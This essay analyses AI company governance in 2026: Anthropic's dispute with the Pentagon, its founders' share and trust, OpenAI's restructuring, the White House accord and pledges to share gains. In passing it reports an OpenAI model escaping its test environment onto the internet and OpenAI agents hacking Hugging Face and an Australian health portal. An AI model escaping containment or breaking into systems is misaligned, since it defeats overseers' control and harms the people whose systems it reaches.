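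According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic had sales of $16 billion in the first half of 2026, a net loss of $80.7 billion and $750 billion in obligations to cloud companies. At that rate, the obligations equal about 23 years of sales. Anthropic therefore has to grow very fast or renegotiate, whatever its founders prefer. The spending shows that they expect enormous growth, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without these obligations.

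### Models and findings that companies hold back

The companies' positions on open-weight models are a better test of what they want, because the spread of these models would probably raise output but weaken the companies that sell access to closed ones. In the summer of 2026, 32 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, signed a letter urging American policymakers not to restrict open-weight models, and Google soon joined. News Anyway reports that Anthropic was the only major developer of frontier models that neither signed nor publicly supported the letter.

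Anthropic's stated reason is that more capable models need stronger safeguards, and people can strip the safeguards out of a model they have downloaded. But open-weight models are also its cheapest competitors, so it has both safety and financial reasons to favor the same policy. OpenAI gave up little by signing, since it released two open-weight models in 2025 and keeps its most powerful ones closed. Both companies' terms also forbid customers to use the models' output to build competing models, a rule that is hard to explain by safety alone.

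Anthropic first gave its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to selected organizations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. This was probably sensible, but it let one company decide which banks could use the model to defend themselves first.

OpenAI has also held models back. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that in September 2026 the company halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its testing environment and reached the open internet. OpenAI also decided not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's safety requirements. Both decisions cost money, but another incident could have cost more, since OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit because its agents had hacked the AI company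 Hugging Face in July. The interruption lasted weeks, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI restricted research findings as well as models, after their AI had found weaknesses in cryptography. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked them to pause this research. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause, but said they had limited access to the findings and were adding safeguards. The safety reason is strong, because publishing an attack before anyone has repaired the weakness would help criminals. The restriction also leaves both companies with valuable knowledge that their competitors lack.

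At first, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company's restrictions are meant for safety or for advantage. The difference should appear later, because a company that wanted only to prevent harm would release a finding once the repairs were finished, while one protecting its position would have reason to withhold it.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic insisted on forbidding the use of its AI model, Claude, for mass surveillance inside the United States or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and refused to let a private supplier decide what it could do with technology it had acquired.

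The talks broke down in February 2026. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that President Trump responded by ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label historically applied to foreign adversaries. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. The company stood to lose a contract worth up to $200 million, along with business from companies that supply the military.

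Anthropic sued in two courts over designations under two different laws, and the results conflict. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticizing it. The government had argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to models it had delivered, but Lin found that the company had no such access in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that days before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its technology. Lin thought that proposal treated the company as essential to national security.

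On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington ruled by two votes to one that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that only Anthropic's actions mattered, though it did not doubt the company's "noble intentions". Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block necessary military work. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it for defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

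On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In a supporting brief, 17 former officials warned that companies could not keep their promises to develop AI safely if the Pentagon could punish any safeguard it disliked (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) called a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed rulings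 that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's refusal is better evidence of what its leaders want than any essay, because it was expensive. But the limits the company defended were narrow. The surveillance rule protected only Americans, and Mukunda mentions reports that the United States used Anthropic's systems in capturing the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Pentagon could also turn to competitors. OpenAI had signed its own contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. Within a day of the ban on Anthropic, it announced a deal to supply classified networks, with its own restrictions on surveillance and weapons.

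The dispute is about which side counts as the owner. Unlike Anthropic's founders, the Pentagon answers to an elected president and to Congress. But existing law may allow more surveillance than the founders would, because legislators wrote much of it before anyone could analyse everyone's data at once. Each side would impose limits that the other would not impose on itself.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

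Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each, but the buyers received little control. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven co-founders own Founder LLC, which holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them can decide the result. At a company value of about $1.5 trillion, the founders' ordinary shares make up a little over 9% of the total.

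The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, so the founders do not choose most of the board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls it a "purpose trust" because trustees manage it to achieve a purpose rather than to benefit particular people. The trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, but a board with a majority of trust-elected directors could.

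The trust lacked that majority shortly before the listing. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that one of the trust's four seats was empty in October. If its three directors had disagreed with the other three, the chief executive would have broken the tie. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, points out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. It is unclear whether the founders' new votes would count towards that majority. loops could not settle such questions because the trust agreement was not public, and Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) also calls the trust opaque.

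Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with at least $2 million of stock or 2% of the company can sue over how directors strike that balance, so someone who lost a job or came under surveillance because of Anthropic's AI could not.

The company has also planned for its founders' departure. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once most of them have gone and their special share has disappeared, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This would slow a hostile takeover, and would also make it harder for shareholders to remove a board that served only itself.

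Investors usually push a company to grow, so these arrangements give the seven founders unusual freedom to slow down. Anthropic warns in its filing that they may make decisions that hurt its profits, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But freedom from investors doesn't make the founders answerable to anyone else, and they could just as easily use it to protect their own position.

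When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation was a weak check on the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California provided a stronger check by letting the reorganization proceed in return for written commitments. One of these requires directors to put the company's mission ahead of shareholders' interests when they decide questions of safety.

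### Rules that companies set for themselves

Anthropic tries to train Claude to refuse to help any person or group take power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It set out this instruction in the constitution it published for the model in January 2026. OpenAI's published rules for its models forbid using them for persecution or mass surveillance.

If this training worked perfectly, AI would not be fully controllable. An owner planning a coup would first have to retrain the model, and employees might notice and object. Davidson's secret loyalties are one way to avoid this obstacle, and an owner whose systems trained their successors without human help might not need to keep the retraining secret. The opposite danger is that a model might misclassify a lawful order as a seizure of power. The appeals court had a similar concern about military customers, who cannot easily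 tell in advance what a supplier has trained its model to refuse.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. It is titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* and Israel National News describe its four steps. Companies should control and monitor their models, have an internal team check that the safeguards work, hire an outside auditor, and set up a board committee to deal with the findings.

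Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the accord has no legal weight and says only that companies "should" take these steps, although it leaves open that Congress might later make them law. The accord also doesn't address how owners use their AI. A system could pass every audit and still track its owner's critics, exactly as the owner wanted.

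AI companies have kept their voluntary promises unevenly. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, based on what each had disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, especially on security, where secrecy can be useful.

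Incident reporting has also been a problem. Görgen writes that OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had broken into Australia's public health portal, but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning their own standards body, partly to decide how companies should report such incidents, and hope to launch it by early 2027.

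The companies also try to influence the laws that could replace these promises. Anthropic spent more on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to News Anyway. Mukunda reports that AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on one Democratic congressional primary in New York, with different companies or their leaders backing different candidates. The winner had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill that the industry opposed. Mukunda thinks the spending still worked as a warning, since every American politician now knows the possible consequences of annoying the industry. A single owner could issue the same warning without rivals funding opposing candidates.

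Most of these restrictions would last only as long as the people they restrict wanted to keep them:

| Arrangement | Whom it restricts | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on surveillance and weapons uses | Customers | The company, for future contracts |
| Model rules against seizing power | Users and, in principle, the company | The company, by retraining the model |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Each company, by ignoring it |
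| Anthropic's trust | Founders and investors, who cannot elect most directors | A large majority of stockholders, under terms not public in October 2026 |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Directors | Directors and shareholders together |
| Commitments to attorneys general | OpenAI and its foundation | OpenAI only with the states' agreement or a court's help |

Lobbying could weaken the last of these too, but it would take several politicians and probably several years.

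### Plans to share the gains

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, The Straits Times reports. Together they hold about 1.7 billion shares, including some options, worth roughly $141 billion at the offer price. Eighty per cent of that is about $113 billion, equivalent to a one-time payment of about $14 to each person on Earth. The founders would choose the causes and the timing, and a pledge like this gives nobody else a right to the money. Giving away shares would not reduce the founders' voting power, because their special share carries no economic value.

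The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and to making society more resilient to AI. As a charity, it cannot legally give its assets to investors, so this money has firmer legal protection than a personal pledge. Its directors still decide which projects to support, and citizens have no legal right to payments from it.

President Trump has said that AI companies "will be very generous" to towns that accept data centres, and will help with their schools and teachers. *Trump hails 'morally binding' AI self-regulation pledge*, in Arab News, quotes the remark but gives no amounts. Some companies may sign local agreements that a town can enforce, but a town has leverage only while a company needs its land, water and electricity.

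Altman proposed a much stronger arrangement in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). The United States would tax large companies at 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, add a similar tax on private land, and distribute the proceeds to all adult citizens. At a value of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic alone would owe $37.5 billion a year, or about $140 for each American adult. In roughly three years, its payments would equal everything its founders have pledged, and they would continue after the founders died. Congress has not adopted the plan, which would give nothing to anyone abroad.

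The legal difference between a gift and a tax matters more than the amounts, because a founder can redirect a gift after an argument with the recipients, while a tax continues until a legislature repeals it.

### What these companies still have to fear

Today's owners behave as they do partly because customers, employees and voters can hurt them. A customer who distrusts OpenAI can buy from Google, and an employee who objects to a military contract can leave for a competitor that would gladly hire them. Eastland reports a poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who support stricter limits on AI. Before the November elections, a president who had dismissed fears of AI disaster as a hoax endorsed outside audits.

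Fear of bad publicity makes AI leaders' good conduct hard to interpret. Suppose half of all AI leaders sincerely oppose mass surveillance, and 80% of them would turn down a contract for it. If only 20% of the other leaders would also turn it down, a refusal raises the probability that a leader is sincere from 50% to 80%. But if the others want to please their staff and customers, perhaps 60% of them would refuse, and a refusal then raises the probability to only 57%. These figures are invented, but whatever the exact numbers, a refusal is weaker evidence of sincerity when fear of bad publicity leads more of the other leaders to refuse too.

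Competition may also push Amodei and Altman to release models sooner than they would like, because a rival would otherwise win their customers. Anthropic has to pay its cloud bills, and OpenAI has to satisfy its investors. If either company became the only owner of advanced AI, it could be more careful, and some of the behaviour that critics attribute to greed might stop.

The courts would be the most serious loss. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon and then ask a judge for protection, and the Pentagon could appeal and win. Both sides waited for rulings because each expected the other to obey them. Anthropic's structure depends on the same expectation, since a special share gives its holder power only if a court will enforce its votes. If an owner's machines ignored the courts, the trust could still elect a new board majority, but the new directors could not make the machines follow their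 instructions.
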